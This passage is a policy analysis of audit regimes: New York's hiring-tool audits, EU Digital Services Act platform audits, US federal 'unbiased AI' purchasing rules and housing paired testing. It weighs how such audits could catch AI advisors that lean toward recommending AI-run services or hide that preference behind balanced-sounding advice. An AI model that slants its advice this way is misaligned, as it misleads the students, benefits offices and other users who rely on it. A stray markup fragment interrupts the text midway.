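The yearly repeat audits didn't work well either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier result. Many reports also gave no version number for the tool, so readers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had.

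The city did little about this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

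The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because rejected applicants seldom know which tool made the decision or how much weight it carried.

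The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources, and it wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the comptroller had found. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

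The law also puts the duty on the employer that uses a tool rather than the company that built it, another weakness that more staff won't fix. A similar law for AI advice would make every benefits office hire an auditor for its chatbot, even though only the developer could retrain the model.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies much less room to decide that it doesn't apply to them, because the European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each designated company must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year.

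The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend improvements. The company then has one month to explain in writing how it will carry them out, or why it won't and what it will do instead. Google (2025), for example, published its response as an "Audit Implementation Report".

Nearly all of the companies get audited. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counted 19 companies that published reports in the first round, at the end of 2024. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, only the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX were missing from the second round a year later.

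The quality of the audits is a bigger problem. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms were audited on their duty to let influencers declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and some checked much less thoroughly than others. In some first-round audits, the platform had defined the benchmark for compliance. An AI developer that could do this might decide that a ten-point lean was a pass.

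X's experience suggests that a company may replace a stricter auditor. FTI Consulting was more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Letting the audited company choose and pay its auditor creates this risk, and the one-month deadline did not prevent it.

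There is little evidence that the audits have changed the platforms themselves. The companies describe improvements in their written responses, but these are their own accounts. The Act also requires the companies to write yearly reports on systemic risks. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared how the first two sets of these reports covered threats to elections and public debate. It found no meaningful progress, even though civil society groups had criticised the first set in detail.

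The clearest changes have followed investigations by the Commission. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. Less than four months later, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, fining X €120 million over its misleading blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, before any company had published an audit, so the fine isn't evidence that a bad audit leads to a penalty.

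Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) reports that the Commission and national regulators spent a year going through the companies' first published risk assessments and audits to identify the most common risks. A list of common risks could help the Commission choose its next investigations, but it doesn't oblige any company to change anything.

These rules will soon apply to ChatGPT, the most popular AI advisor. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. It is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the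 DSA*. The designation also strengthens the case for giving approved researchers access to OpenAI's data under the Act.

The first platforms' duties began in August 2023, and their audits became public about 15 months later. On the same timetable, the first audit of OpenAI's ChatGPT would become public in spring 2028.

That audit wouldn't necessarily test ChatGPT's advice. The Act requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks, including harm to fundamental rights such as a high level of consumer protection. An auditor could therefore ask whether OpenAI had considered that ChatGPT might steer students toward expensive AI courses. But the auditor could accept a reasonable written assessment without asking ChatGPT any questions about careers. A lean in advice to a benefits office would be harder to treat as a consumer protection risk, because the office isn't a consumer. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026),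 in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

### When the buyer defines neutrality

The US government has tried to influence AI models as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That December, the White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

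Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and objectively, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

Vendors show compliance mostly through documents. Every vendor must supply:

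- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The guidance requires no outside audit and sets no failing score, so an agency could accept a vendor's description of its own tests.

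Agencies should write the principles into contracts as material terms, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor may then have to pay the cost of removing its model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its purchasing staff in May.

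It is hard to know whether any of this has changed a model. The guidance doesn't require agencies to publish the vendors' documents, the users' complaints or any corrections that follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the executive order, which may have encouraged them. But both had other reasons to look even-handed, and they may have started the work before the order.

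`-free notes, not the prose.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The order also shows the risk of letting a government define neutrality. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of a biased social agenda. The order gives no example of a conservative bias. A developer that trained its model to avoid racial stereotypes could reasonably wonder whether the government would call this ideology. If the next president chose different examples, the government could reclassify a neutral model as biased even though its answers had not changed.

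The guidance has a similar gap. Agencies can ask what a vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government except the federal one. A vendor might therefore have to disclose a change made for Colorado or the EU, but not one made to please the White House.

The 60% finding would probably not count as a violation. A preference for software over staff isn't obviously partisan, and a lean that a model acquired by accident from its training text isn't intentional. An agency could still call the lean a failure of objectivity.

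The guidance allows a judgement that the user asked for or can see, and this part would suit a lean audit well. An advisor that openly said "I generally recommend AI-run services" would mislead a benefits manager much less than one that hid the same preference behind balanced language.

### Matched testers in the housing market

In a paired test for housing discrimination, two people, for example one white and one Black, pose as home-seekers with similar incomes, savings and needs. They separately ask the same agent about the same advertised home and write down what the agent tells and shows them. This is much like the label swap in the benefits-office test, except that the person changes instead of the label.

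Paired testing can't detect a harmful policy that a company applies equally to everyone, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002). If an auditor changed only the person asking, the test would miss a chatbot that steered everyone toward AI. The benefits-office test would catch this because it changes the label on the option.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has used paired tests to track discrimination about once a decade. Conversable Economist (2016) lists national studies from 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The first three each involved about 3,000 to 4,000 tests, and the last more than 8,000.

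Researchers in such a study visit many agents, usually only once each, and follow the same procedure every time. They can estimate how common discrimination is in a city or country, but one visit is weak evidence about any one agent. An agent might show the second visitor fewer homes because somebody rented one that morning. Over thousands of tests, such accidents should favour white and Black testers about equally often, so researchers can subtract the share of tests in which Black testers did better from the share in which white testers did better. If those shares were 15% and 25%, the net difference would be 10 points.

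An enforcement test investigates a particular company, often because of a complaint. Investigators may send several pairs of testers to the same office, and they keep detailed records for use in court. Freiberg and Squires call testing "the single most effective investigative tool" for collecting evidence of illegal housing discrimination.

The two kinds of test also have very different legal weight. No enforcement followed directly from the tests in the 2000 national study, even where an agent had clearly favoured the white tester. An enforcement test can be the main evidence in a lawsuit, and sometimes the tester can sue. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black tester who had received false information about available flats could sue, even though she never intended to rent one.

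Blatant discrimination declined over the decades these studies covered. The Habitat Group's *Study Finds Decline in Blatant Discrimination While Unequal Treatment Persists* (2013) reports that by 2012, agents rarely refused to meet minority home-seekers but still told them about and showed them fewer homes. A home-seeker would find this almost impossible to notice, so the 2012 study's researchers argued that enforcement couldn't depend heavily on individual complaints, according to Black America Web's *Housing Discrimination* (2013). Someone getting advice from a chatbot would find its lean just as hard to notice.

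Public attitudes also changed, so the decline doesn't prove that testing worked. *Fair housing enforcement and changes in discrimination between 1989 and 2000* offers a better comparison, between metropolitan areas covered by both of those national studies. Discrimination against Black home-seekers fell more in areas where state and local bodies had done more enforcement with HUD's support. The link was especially consistent for the amount of money courts had awarded.

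The same pattern didn't appear for Hispanic home-seekers. Enforcement on their behalf was much rarer, perhaps too rare to have a measurable effect. Enforcement may not have been the cause for Black home-seekers either. In a city where attitudes were improving quickly, discrimination might fall while spending on fair housing rose, and a correlation can't rule that out.

### Which features went with change?

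The four cases differ in ways that could explain their results:

| | New York hiring audits | EU platform audits | Federal purchasing | Housing enforcement tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rule applies | Largely the employer | The Commission, based on user numbers | The agency buying the model | Federal law, with few exemptions |
| Deadline to respond to a bad result | None | One month, in writing | A reasonable period to correct it | Set by the court or agency |
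| Retest | Yearly, but often missing | Yearly | Optional | Optional |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The audit and the company's response | Not required | Usually, if the case goes to court |
| Who acts on a bad result | Nobody has to | The Commission, if it chooses | The agency buying the model | HUD, state agencies, private groups or the tester |

Stating clearly which firms must be audited probably does the most to get audits done. Nearly every designated platform published an audit, compared with 18 of the 391 employers in New York. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the platforms are fewer, larger and easier to watch, and they risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. There is also no sign that clear coverage alone improves a product.

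There is only weak evidence that a deadline to respond changes what firms do. The EU's one-month rule reliably gets companies to produce a document, but they can comply by explaining why they disagree. None of the four cases tests a fixed deadline for correcting the problem, which would be harder to meet with a document alone.

Repeating an audit can show whether behaviour has changed, but nobody has isolated the effect of the repeat audit itself on behaviour. Because researchers kept using similar methods, the national housing studies could show that blatant discrimination had fallen. In New York, overwritten reports and missing version numbers made most such comparisons impossible.

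Publication of audits allowed Wright, Gerchick, the comptroller and their colleagues to find problems the city had missed, but it also gave New York employers a reason to withhold bad audits. A regulator could reduce this problem by receiving every audit directly and publishing it, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

The evidence, mainly the housing study, best supports the view that audit rules change what firms do when an enforcer reads the reports and acts on them. TikTok's withdrawal of its rewards programme also fits, although the Commission acted without relying on an audit. The New York review shows only that the city overlooked at least 16 potential problems, not that employers would have fixed them if the city had noticed.
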